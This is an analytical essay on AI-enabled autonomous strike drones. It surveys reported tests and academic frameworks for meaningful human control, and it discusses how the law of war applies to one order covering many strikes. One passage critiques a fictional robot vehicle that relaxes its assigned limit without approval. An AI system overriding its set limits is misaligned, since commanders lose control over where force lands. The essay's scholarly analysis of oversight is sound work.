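Such drones were still rare in the war when this happened. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither side was using AI drones at scale by June 2025. More than a year later, Meduza wrote that the only large-scale use of machine vision had been to lock on to a target an operator had already chosen. But Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody has reported deaths from the Crimean tests.

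Some drones already in service can probably work either way. LB.ua reports that Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses the Bumblebee, a drone from a company owned by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its software can pick out a target that matches one in its database, lock on and steer the drone into it, with or without a pilot.

### A test range in Sweden

The Swedish test, reported in September 2026, took place in January at an event held by the arms company BAE Systems Bofors in Karlskoga. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) describes a small drone flying over a snowy test range, where it detected several objects and rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. BAE's drone used AI from the Swedish startup Scaleout Systems.

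People defined what the NATO-backed drone would do, set its limits, including the area, and pressed the button that started the mission. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, stresses that the drone relied on a map people had drawn. Within the mapped area, the drone found possible targets, ranked them and attacked the top-ranked one.

Reports differ on whether the drone was in contact with anyone. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) claims "zero external comms" in its headline, while InternetUA says that a pilot stood by with a continuous connection. Both could be right if the software needed no link and the pilot had one but never used it. In that case a person was on the loop throughout, and the test would show that a small onboard model can do the targeting by itself, but not that anyone was willing to let it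 do so unsupervised.

BAE's press release about the event mentioned some 20 participating companies and a visit by the defence minister, but not the hit. The omission is strange if the strike was the highlight, though the company may just not have wanted to advertise a drone that picks its own targets. The public account appears to depend mostly on Scaleout.

The Swedish drone differed from older weapons in this test because it ranked its targets. A Harpy attacks a radar because the signal matches its library, whereas the drone compared several possible targets and selected the most valuable. Someone presumably specified beforehand that an engineering vehicle matters more than, for example, a truck. In the valley, a ranking like this would determine where the last few warheads go. It would not account for bystanders unless the people who wrote it had included them, even though the most valuable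 vehicle may well be parked next to the houses.

The Swedish drone's computer, a Jetson Orin Nano, belongs to the same inexpensive family as the ones in the Russian wreckage, so armed forces evidently don't need rare hardware to make a drone that recognises targets.

### Libya in 2020

For several years, the standard example of an autonomous attack on people came from the Libyan civil war. A UN panel of experts wrote in 2021 that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used drones and other weapons to hunt down retreating fighters in 2020. The panel named the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, as one of these weapons, and said that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

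The panel's report described what the Kargu-2 could do, but did not identify a particular strike in which the drone had chosen the target, or a person who had died in one. The Kargu-2 can also work under an operator's control, and the report does not rule out that the crews in Libya used it that way. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) says that the drone "might have been used autonomously" to attack people, and Brookings' *Applying arms control frameworks to autonomous weapons* uses a similar "may have". The Bakhmut claim is stronger in one respect, because someone with direct knowledge says that the people who launched the drones meant them to choose targets.

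### Software that chooses the tactics

In all of these cases, the machine mainly had to recognise a target in an area or at a place people had chosen. An order like the one in the valley also leaves the machine to decide when to strike and which drone goes where. Companies have tested that part separately.

*Auterion demonstrates a multi-manufacturer drone strike under real conditions* (Biggs, 2025) reported in December 2025 that Auterion, a company based in Munich, had run a strike with ten drones from several manufacturers. Eight were small quadcopter-type drones of the kind pilots usually fly by video, and two had fixed wings. People set the target and supervised. The company's software, Nemyx, controlled the timing and assigned what each drone would attack.

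A month later, on 13 January 2026, Auterion showed a smaller version at a US military range in Florida, as part of the Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026), one operator used the software to send three armed drones against three separate targets at once. The company calls this a global first. The number of drones per person was new, but the operator still directed the attack.

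Scout AI's February 2026 demonstration, which began with a typed command, automated more of the planning. The Public reports that it used seven AI agents. There was only one truck to destroy, so the agents had a lot of freedom to choose the method but almost none to choose the target.

The Pentagon is seeking software of this sort through its orchestrator contest. The contest is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but not that such a system has worked in a realistic test. The Florida trial was not part of the contest.

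### How close each case comes

No case clearly involves a weapon free to choose both its targets and its tactics. The first case in the table is the closest match to a general tasking order. The table omits Libya because nobody has established what the crews there told the drones to do.

| | Who chose the particular target | Tactics left to the machine | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakhmut, about 2024 | The drones, from anything in an area | Searching, and when to strike | One manufacturer's word |
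| Scout AI, February 2026 | People, since there was one truck | Planning, and dividing the work | Company demonstration |
| Sweden, January 2026 | The drone, from several objects | Searching and the approach | Demonstration, apparently on the AI supplier's account |
| Auterion, December 2025 | People | Timing, and which drone attacked what | Company demonstration |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | People chose the station, and the drone was to choose an object there | The final approach | Ukrainian analysis of wreckage |

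The Bakhmut test comes first because its drones decided what to attack, and could do so several times on one order. The tactics were probably crude, since ten drones that each attack whatever they see don't need a plan, and accounts of the test don't describe them dividing up the area or coordinating their strikes. The drones searched for targets within a set area and did very little to identify what they found.

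Bakhmut seems a better match than Scout AI for a discussion of human control, because the choice of target determines who gets attacked, which the choice of route usually doesn't. The same reasoning puts Sweden slightly above Auterion, although Auterion's software controlled more drones. The gap is small because the timing of a strike can also affect who is nearby when it happens. Someone who thinks planning is the essence of a general tasking order could reasonably put Scout AI first, since its system was the only one that took a goal in words and worked out the steps.

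Three identified people died in the Zaporizhzhia case, but it comes last here because its operators gave the drone less autonomy than the Swedish testers did.

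## What meaningful human control requires

Near Bakhmut, in Zaporizhzhia and in Karlskoga, people launched the drones and chose at least the area where they would search for targets. Most participants in the debate think human control requires more than that, but they disagree about how much more. In 2013, the campaign group Article 36 gave this additional requirement its usual name when it called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" in a paper on British policy.

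Article 36 started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without human control, and that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer signals, without understanding what is going on, has no real control. It used "meaningful" as a placeholder for whatever else control requires, and wrote that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would leave the same question open.

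Several writers have since tried to answer it, and the example of the thirty drones is a good test of their answers. We will call the field with 30 military and 10 civilian vehicles the convoy field, and the one with 4 military and 36 civilian vehicles the market field. About 2% of strikes are wrong in the convoy field and a third in the market field. We also assume that the commander knows the usual traffic in each field and can recall the drones by radio unless the enemy jams the link.

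### Control over each attack

By 2016 Article 36 had settled on four elements of control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that the people who use it can understand how it works.
- Users have accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology, and the place where they will use it.
- A person makes a timely judgement and acts on it, and can intervene in time if necessary.
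- Someone is accountable. This includes the commander, but also the people who build and maintain the system and those who supply the information.

Article 36 argues that a weapon's predictability depends less on the machine itself than on how it interacts with its surroundings, so a commander has less control when the weapon operates over a larger area or for longer. People and vehicles come and go, and the commander's aims may change. A larger area reduces control only when the surroundings are similarly complex, since a commander may understand a large stretch of open sea better than a small piece of farmland. If a weapon runs for a long time, someone may need to be able to stop it.

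The group accepts that one attack can include several strikes on several objects, but it insists that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. It worries that autonomous weapons will broaden the concept of an attack, a legal term with disputed limits, until a single judgement covers a whole operation. People could then truthfully say they had judged every attack while knowing almost nothing about any particular strike.

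Article 36 discusses a case much like the convoy field, in which a weapon strikes the individual vehicles of a group. It says this might be reasonable if the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows about. One judgement could therefore cover a column of thirty army trucks driving through together. But the field is 20 square kilometres, nearly 300 times the area that a CBU-105 covers, and the order lasts six hours. Long after the column has gone, the drones would still attack vehicles that arrived later and that nobody had considered. The order lasts too long, though a commander could fix that by ending it when the column has passed.

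The market field has no such group. Four military vehicles arrive at unknown times among 36 civilian ones, and each would need a new judgement.

None of the four elements comes with a threshold. Article 36 asks at what point a commander's understanding of a wider and wider area becomes too diluted for a legal assessment, and concedes that neither existing law nor its own list provides the answer. A general who thinks a weapon can act on one order for six hours and a campaigner who thinks six minutes is too long could both endorse the whole list. The group replies that it meant to structure a debate, not end it, which is reasonable for a campaign paper but of little use to a commander. The elements do still allow comparisons. Anyone who accepts them has to agree that, other things being equal, a one-hour order leaves a person with more control than a six-hour order.

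### The precedent of older weapons

A working paper by two American defence researchers, Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, starts from how people control weapons today. It arrives at three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
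3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the operators have had proper training, so that people can control its use effectively.

This resembles the 2013 version of Article 36's list, which consisted of adequate information, a positive action by a person to start the attack, and accountability. The two sides differ in how much they expect "adequate" or "enough" to rule out.

Horowitz and Scharre imagine a person in a room who presses a button every time a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. This person fires the weapon but hardly controls it. In Horowitz and Scharre's view, a fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range does have enough control. The pilot has seconds to decide and gets all the information from sensors and computers, but combines it with other knowledge about the weapon and the situation to judge whether to fire.

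The main argument for such a modest standard is historical. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on these weapons, proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have lacked full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A standard that hardly any weapon has ever met can't be used to identify what is new about autonomous ones. They add that at least 30 countries have defensive guns and missiles that fire under supervision without anyone pressing a button for each target.

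This is a good reply to the committee's wording, but a weak defence of the thirty drones. The thrower can't recall the rock, but it lands within seconds, close to where the thrower aimed. Ignorance of the target area was tolerable because so little could change in that time, whereas the drones search for six hours, long enough for much more to change. Scharre seems to accept that precedent has limits, since Scharre and Kelley Sayler write in a CNAS brief (2016) that a weapon free to select its own targets over a wide area raises new legal, ethical and safety questions. The older systems haven't always worked well either. Horowitz and Scharre note that the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing the pilots, and they cite this as a real example of an error for which it may be hard to hold any person responsible.

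Horowitz and Scharre say that finding the right level for human control is important, but they do not choose one. The person exercising control could be the officer who writes the rules of engagement, the commander who orders an attack, or the engineer who designs the weapon. If good rules of engagement were enough, almost any weapon would meet the requirement.

The convoy field probably satisfies the three components. The commander knows the traffic and can expect about one strike in fifty to be wrong. The testers would need to have included local vehicles, because otherwise nobody would know about the farm truck that looks like an army truck from above. In the market field, the commander knows enough to see that a third of the strikes will probably hit civilian vehicles, and so cannot ensure that the strikes are lawful. A commander who didn't know the traffic would not satisfy the three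 components either, for lack of information.

A difficult case is an order that takes effect while a road is carrying convoys and remains in force when the road is carrying market traffic. The commander had enough information when giving the order at midnight, but does that information have to remain sufficient until the last strike? Older weapons offer no guidance, because a pilot whose missile is in the air for a minute never faces this question.

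### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes its idea of control from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic person who sees someone in need of help across the street may recognise a strong reason to go out but be unable to act on it, and so lack the relevant kind of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the mechanism through which a commander acts, and derive two necessary conditions for control.

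They call one of the conditions tracking. The system must respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. To make this more exact they borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if things were different. For the drones, it comes to this:

- If a vehicle were military, the drones would treat it as military.
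- If the same vehicle were not military, the drones would not treat it as military.

Both statements have to hold across a wide range of possible situations, not just the ones that came up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but researchers found that it was tracking the wrong property, the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A drone that had learned to recognise army trucks by the churned mud around them might do equally well in tests.

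The system must also respond when people's reasons change. If the commander learns that a ceasefire begins at three, the drones should stop at three. If the link is jammed, they will not stop unless the order already covered that case.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may rightly blame them for what it does. Suppose the programmers know the drones' weaknesses but think the commander is responsible for how the army uses them. The commander accepts the responsibility but overrates the drones. The tracing condition is not met, because neither the programmers nor the commander meet both requirements.

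Neither condition requires a person to be present when the drones strike. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, yet we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. In the same way, responsibility for a strike at four in the morning can go back to an order given at midnight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly agree with the scholar Mark Roorda, who thinks that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they deploy a weapon. But they doubt that commanders understand such weapons well enough, and conclude that the robots of their time would not be under meaningful human control if the robots started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. They leave open whether future weapons could be.

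#### Can a system that plans its own tactics satisfy tracking?

If an autonomous weapon's software chooses routes and timing, it has to respond to the reasons that bear on those choices as well as recognize targets accurately. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on an expert meeting, includes one speaker's example of a ground robot with strict limits on what it may attack but complete freedom in how it gets there. The robot might drive through a village and harm civilians on the way.

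The army truck is alone on a bridge at 2:10 and beside a row of houses at 2:14. If the planning software only counts destroyed trucks, it would strike at 2:14 whether or not the houses were there. So it fails to track the commander's reason for sparing the houses, even if it never mistakes a farmer's truck for an army truck. Software that gave weight to people near the target would strike at 2:10, or wait until the truck had left the village.

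Someone also has to verify the planner's behavior, but it can produce far more plans than anyone can test. There are 4³⁰ ways to assign thirty drones to four sectors of a field, or about a billion billion, without counting how the drones might then move. It is easier for developers to check every proposed strike against a fixed rule, such as a minimum distance from buildings, whatever plan the strike belongs to. Testers then need to verify the rule and the sensors it relies on, rather than every plan.

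A system that plans its own tactics can probably satisfy tracking only for reasons that somebody anticipated and that its sensors can detect. If nobody gave the drones data on the Thursday market, they can't take it into account, although a lieutenant from the area would.

#### Whose reasons, and how reliably?

The drones have the same error rates in both fields, so by Nozick's test they track the difference between military and civilian vehicles equally well in both. Yet far more of their strikes are wrong in the market field. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do say that the necessary reliability varies with the context. But whether the drones are reliable enough then depends on a threshold, which they do not supply.

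They also have to decide whose reasons count. The system may respond to the reasons of its designers, or of lawmakers, even where these differ from the operator's. They accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can still have meaningful control over it. Similarly, a soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian is in control of the rifle. Control of this kind therefore can't replace the rules on whom one may attack. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, sees an ambiguity in current work on the framework and tries to resolve it so that designers can put the idea into practice.

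Mixed traffic on farmland is an unstructured environment, so the drones fail in both fields. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that changing the surroundings can also achieve control. Their example is a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists and gets its own lane. If the army could actually keep civilians out of the convoy field, the drones would have much less to respond to and might pass.

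### Levels that depend on the mission

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, think no single standard of human control fits every weapon. A gun that shoots down missiles at sea and a drone that hunts vehicles near a village need different amounts of control. But they want human control to serve the same purposes everywhere. People should catch the machine's mistakes before civilians suffer from them, someone should remain criminally responsible, and a moral agent should make life-and-death decisions.

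To describe the amounts, they slightly adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the person does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Neither of these |
| L2 | Chooses which target to attack | Suggests several targets |
| L3 | Must approve before the attack | Selects the target |
| L4 | Watches, and can stop the attack | Selects and attacks |
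| L5 | Sets the goals at the planning stage or at launch | Selects and attacks with no further human part |

In the older terms, a person is in the loop at L1 to L3, on the loop at L4 and out of the loop at L5. A weapon acting on a general tasking order operates at L5, or at L4 if someone monitors it over a working link.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose L1 or L2 as the default for every weapon. States could allow less control only by agreeing internationally on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. These exceptions would be if-then rules based on the mission, where the weapon operates and how it works. L4 might be acceptable for weapons that only defend against objects such as incoming shells. L3 might be acceptable when people chose the target during planning and the operator only confirms that nothing has changed, or when the weapon operates in a desert or stretch of high sea with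 no civilians. A weapon that loiters, swarms or relies on machine learning should normally stay at L1 or L2.

They reject L5 unless the time and space are so narrow that the person still effectively chooses the target. They accept a salvo of missiles fired at one particular line of tanks and count it as L1, even though the missiles coordinate to determine which tank each will hit.

The thirty drones loiter, swarm and hunt vehicles for hours without approval, so they fail in both fields whatever the traffic. To pass without a special exception, they would have to let a person choose the targets. That workload looks manageable when forty vehicles pass in six hours, an average of one every nine minutes. It would be much harder if thirty army trucks came through in five minutes. If the enemy jammed the link, the drones would have to hold their fire. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept that limit,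 but an army that had bought the drones to cope with jamming might not.

Armed forces sometimes accept the need for human control over which targets a weapon attacks. As Amoroso and Tamburrini recount, an early version of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, could only search for targets by itself. This conflicted with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a version that let a person pick the target with a laser.

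A more serious weakness is that the scale measures who acts but not how well they do it. The person who presses a button whenever the bulb lights up is at L3. A tired operator who approves everything at L3 might prevent fewer mistakes than an alert one with a veto at L4. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognize this problem. They warn that supervision at machine speed can become a formality, and that people trust software too readily, especially when they can only overrule it. They sensibly propose software that explains its choices and operators who know its limits, but this brings back Horowitz and Scharre's original questions about information and training, which assigning a level does not settle.

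The default would also be hard to relax, because every exception needs international agreement and Geneva works by consensus. The proposal would therefore come close to banning general tasking orders on land. Its supporters may not mind, but the scheme would be less flexible than its different levels suggest.

### Moving control to the order

The remaining proposals replace control with command. Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, thinks people cannot decide carefully at the speed of some autonomous weapons, or stay attentive to others that do nothing for days. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023) therefore suggests that people think through their decisions beforehand. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they want if they become unable to decide for themselves.

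An *advance control directive* would do the same for a weapon that will be out of contact. It would describe what the system can do, the conditions it can work in, and its authorised missions and limits. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, specify who is responsible for which functions, and require the system to keep records for later review. Before signing, the commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They could slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that a person could follow them. During the mission, the system could take only the actions that the directive had authorised.

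Devitt argues that an army that thinks an autonomous attack is justified should have to write a directive for it, but does not argue that any particular attack is justified. The commander must also have the relevant facts. A commander who has seen only part of the test results is not in a position to take responsibility, just as a patient who signs a form after being given misleading information has not really consented.

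In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make a bolder proposal than the earlier one of the same title. They base it on mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves subordinates to work out how to carry it out. They understand meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, and find it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then hold them back in this way. Constant supervision takes time and requires a radio link that the enemy can attack. They would have people set the purpose and limits while the machine handles execution.

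Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional story about an unarmed robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses a partly covered one. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this but has no signal, and takes the detour anyway. When the message gets through, the commander approves. They present the vehicle's decision as the kind of disciplined initiative one would hope for in a human team.

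#### Is this just a new name for losing control?

Critics could accuse both proposals of merely renaming the loss of control, because the commander decides less than before while the word "command" suggests more authority. One way to test this charge is to ask what the commander gains in return for giving up the power to intervene, and whether the proposal would forbid any orders.

Devitt's proposal does fairly well on both counts, because the commander gains time to think and a much better idea of what the drones will do. In a hundred simulated nights in the market field, the team would see about 360 correct strikes and 180 wrong ones, and one hopes the lawyer would refuse to go ahead. An order that nobody had rehearsed, or that went beyond the directive, would be forbidden. These are real restrictions, and people impose them while they can still change the outcome.

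A directive could even deal with changing traffic. In the convoy field the drones would classify about 69% of all vehicles as military, and in the market field about 14%. The directive could require them to stop if fewer than half of the last ten vehicles matched the target profile. This would catch the usual shift from convoy to market traffic. It would not work if the farmers all drove the truck that the drones mistake for an army truck, because the drones would be checking their surroundings with the same faulty classifier that caused the wrong strikes, and nearly everything would match.

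Devitt acknowledges much evidence suggesting that advance care directives, the medical precedent, often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses take unexpected turns and it is very hard to discuss all of them beforehand. Devitt tells armies to take this seriously, but adds that they can restrict a machine to a few functions, which isn't possible with a patient. That helps with the machine's behaviour but not the enemy's, and an enemy, unlike an illness, will look for situations that the directive left out.

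Hepworth and colleagues have more trouble answering this charge. Their commander gets a choice of routes with the risks set out, confirmation that the vehicle has understood the order, and reports along the way. The vehicle has also passed tests for this kind of mission. But when the 5% limit got in the way, the vehicle relaxed it and began a detour before the commander's approval arrived. In the story this is harmless, and a human driver with a bleeding passenger would have done the same. Drones that find too few trucks and extend their search by 7%, however, may kill someone outside the assigned area, and approval after that would be useless. If a machine may relax its limits whenever it is out of contact, the commander controls little beyond the purpose of the mission. Under Deveraux's far stricter reading of American policy, such a machine must come home or destroy itself.

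Hepworth and colleagues also partly give up on prediction, although Article 36 puts predictability first on its list. They want to shape the machine's decisions through constraints and preferences rather than foresee what it will do in every case. There is little evidence for relying on the machine's interpretation. An earlier study gave a mixed answer on whether machines can work from a commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues answer yes, based on their own story and a review of recent research. The story can show what they have in mind, but the vehicle in it interprets its orders correctly because they wrote it that way. They still agree with the earlier study that mutual trust, which most of the armies they compare list as a principle of mission command, does not apply to machines.

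Those who argue that an order alone provides control are right that a radio link is a weakness and that armies assign responsibility through command. These points show that supervision has drawbacks, but they don't establish that an order provides control without it.

### Verdicts on the thirty drones

None of these writers discusses the thirty drones, so the verdicts below come from applying their conditions to the example, and some are debatable.

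| | Convoy field | Market field | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Only while the known column is passing | No | A new judgement for each new group of vehicles |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes, if testing covered local vehicles | No | Drones that make far fewer mistakes |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No | No | Keeping civilians out of the area |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | No | A person who picks the targets, or an agreed exception |
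| Devitt | Yes, after a rehearsal and a signed directive | Probably not | A rehearsal with very different results |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Yes, if the drones have passed tests for such a mission | Unclear, as they set no limit on expected errors | Limits that the drones may not relax |

Nobody clearly approves of the market field, but that is an easy case, since few armies would defend an order under which a third of the strikes hit civilian vehicles. The accounts disagree about the convoy field, which is the sort of order a competent army would want to give. Two governments could both support meaningful human control, and one could then send out the drones while the other called it a violation.

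The vague wording probably did help people to agree in the early years. The ICRC reported in 2016 that government experts broadly agreed on keeping "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" human control, but were less clear about its type and degree. They could hardly have agreed so quickly on a number of hours or on a level from L1 to L5. Article 36 wanted the phrase to open up space for negotiation, and the phrase also gave diplomats something to discuss besides the definition of autonomy.

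But people soon defined the phrase in different ways. Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines it as control over the selection and engagement of targets, which on a strict reading rules out the convoy field as well. Horowitz and Scharre had warned a year earlier that an undefined phrase might seem to resolve the problem while being "an empty platitude". A month after publishing their three components, their think tank, CNAS (2015), declined to say whether the concept was useful or necessary. The experts in Geneva have since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which again does not settle whether the convoy field is ruled out.

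The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in 2013, and its vagueness still seems to hide more disagreement than it resolves. A government that wants to know whether a rival would order drones into the convoy field learns almost nothing from the rival's support for the phrase. It would learn more by asking how long such an order may stay in effect and who must be able to stop the drones.

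## Whether the law of war treats one order as one attack

Suppose the commander sends the thirty drones into the convoy field at midnight, and by six in the morning they have destroyed 27 army vehicles. That could count as one attack or as 27. Most of the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to an "attack", so the answer affects how often someone has to perform them. If the whole night is one attack (the one-attack reading), a single legal assessment at midnight might be enough. If every strike is an attack (the strike-by-strike reading), it seems that someone must assess each vehicle, which would come close to per-strike approval.

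The choice also determines how much military gain a commander may weigh against civilian deaths. One of the 27 vehicles might be a truck parked beside a bus, where a strike would kill 20 passengers. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander must weigh those deaths against the value of destroying one truck, and the strike is almost certainly unlawful. If the whole night is one attack, the commander may weigh them against the value of destroying all 27 vehicles, and some lawyers might accept that.

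The two readings also treat mistakes differently. When a drone hits a farmer's van, under the strike-by-strike reading there is no military gain to weigh against the loss, because the drone attacked only a civilian object. Under the one-attack reading, a commander could count the van as an expected civilian loss from stopping the army's traffic. In the convoy field, that loss averages half a van per night for 27 army vehicles, which seems small.

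### Attacks in Protocol I

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I counts any act of violence against the enemy as an attack, even one committed in defence. The definition covers a ship's gun shooting down a missile, but it sets no minimum or maximum size for an attack and no starting point. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about what makes up an attack and how long it lasts, whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

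Article 51 limits when an attacker can treat several targets as one. Under Article 51(4), an attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective. Article 51(5)(a), the rule against area bombing, prohibits an attacker from bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town, village or similar concentration of civilians as if they were one. If a town has a barracks at one end and a fuel depot at the other, an air force cannot treat everything between them as a single target.

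This rule fits the thirty drones only loosely. They aim at individual vehicles, and forty vehicles spread over 20 square kilometres are hardly a concentration of civilians. One could even infer that an attacker may, under the Protocol, treat several objectives as one in open country. But under this rule attackers may not define their target as broadly as they like, at least where civilians live. States extended the rule beyond bombing to mines in a 1996 CCW protocol.

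The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) compares the expected civilian harm from an attack with its "concrete and direct" military advantage. The bus example shows how much this comparison depends on the size of the attack.

The duties in Article 57 differ in scope. Its opening paragraph requires constant care to spare civilians in all "military operations", a term wider than "attack" that includes troop movements. Keeping armed drones in the air all night is a military operation whether it counts as one attack or many, so this duty applies throughout. The next paragraph applies to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify "the objectives to be attacked", choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from disproportionate attacks. An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target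 is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Treating the drones' whole night as one attack is less convenient for commanders than it first appears, because the duty to cancel the attack then lasts all six hours. A good assessment at midnight can make the launch lawful, but the commander still has that duty at one o'clock.

More than 170 states are parties to Protocol I, including Russia, Ukraine, China and Britain. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not, but customary law, the general practice that states accept as legally binding, still applies to them. The ICRC's study of customary law lists matching rules for all these provisions, including Rule 14 on proportionality and Rules 15 to 21 on precautions. The United States has criticised the study's methods, but *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) also treats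 Article 57(2) as custom that binds every state. The customary rules use the word "attack" too, so they also leave open how large a single attack can be.

### How much fits into one attack

The best support for the one-attack reading comes from ten countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia. They have declared that the military advantage to consider is the advantage from the attack "as a whole and not only from isolated or particular parts". The ICRC lists the American law of war manual alongside their declarations.

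The ICRC accepts some pooling of strikes when judging proportionality, but only if they are related and fall within a finite event. Strikes may be related, for example, because together they destroy one composite target, as when loitering weapons raid several radars of one air-defence system. Destroying each radar offers more military advantage because the others are also being destroyed, and the attacker may take this into account when assessing each strike. Unrelated strikes must each be proportionate on their own.

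Striking a column of thirty trucks from one battalion would probably count as one attack, but striking trucks that cross the field on separate errands over six hours probably would not. The commander could reply that the real target was the supply route, but by that reasoning a weeks-long bombing campaign against a road could also count as one attack.

Even for the column, the ICRC's version requires the commander to weigh the bus passengers' deaths against the military value of destroying one truck, not all 27 vehicles, though the truck may be worth more as part of the column.

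The declarations also concern only military advantage. Under them, a commander can consider the advantage of destroying one truck together with that of destroying others, but this does not make a particular vehicle any more likely to be an army truck. The strike-by-strike reading therefore seems right for verification, and pooling strikes can at most affect the military advantage side of the proportionality comparison.

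### Twenty-seven attacks that begin at midnight

The ICRC regards each engagement of a particular person or object as a separate attack, but it does not demand an assessment before each strike. It holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the commander starts 27 attacks at midnight, including one on a truck that may still be in a garage forty kilometres away.

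Treating activation as the start of an attack resembles how the law already treats mines. A soldier who lays a mine has finished acting long before anyone drives over it, and the 1996 protocol applies several of its rules when the soldier lays the mine. Other lawyers put the start of an attack later, for instance when the weapon releases force against a target it has selected. The ICRC chose activation mainly because people must make the legal assessments and have no later opportunity to do so, but this reason will not persuade anyone who doubts that people must make them.

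If the ICRC is right, the commander must ensure at midnight that every possible strike until six will be lawful, wherever in the field it occurs and whatever triggers it. The commander must also allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes.

The ICRC would call an attack indiscriminate if it sent a weapon after troop carriers when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. Ten civilian vehicles cross the convoy field, and the drones wrongly strike 5% of such vehicles. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In the market field, with 36 civilian vehicles, it is about 84%. Under this very demanding standard, the commander could probably not send the drones into either field, even though only one strike in fifty would be wrong in the convoy field.

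### Does a person have to make the judgement?

SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) describes two views of what the law of war regulates. One view is that it regulates effects, so armed forces may use any mix of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. The other is that it also requires people to make certain evaluations.

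Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* argues that existing law already requires people to judge each attack, so the group objects to stretching the concept of an attack to cover a whole operation. Richard Moyes of Article 36 took a stricter position at a 2016 ICRC meeting, in remarks that Sari quotes. He argued that a person must apply legal judgement to an attack on "that specific military objective at that time", and that programming a machine to do it instead abandons human agency under the law. The Geneva Academy also appeals to human dignity and human rights, and calls for active control over every individual attack, exercised continuously or at least frequently.

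The ICRC argues from the wording of Article 57 that those who plan or decide upon an attack are people, so people must determine whether it is lawful. It accepts that machines may perform technical tasks, but not that they may make this determination.

It adds that the judgement must be specific to the context, since the baker's van is a lawful target only while it carries mortar bombs. People's status can change too. A civilian who steals weapons from an army base is a lawful target while doing it to help the enemy, but not when stealing for profit. The ICRC says nobody can reduce such assessments to numbers in a target profile.

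This is convincing for people and for vehicles like the van, but less so for tanks, whose status rarely changes. The ICRC itself considers autonomous weapons less risky against objects that are military by nature. A person watching through a drone's camera could not see the thief's motive either, so adding a human judge would not supply the missing information.

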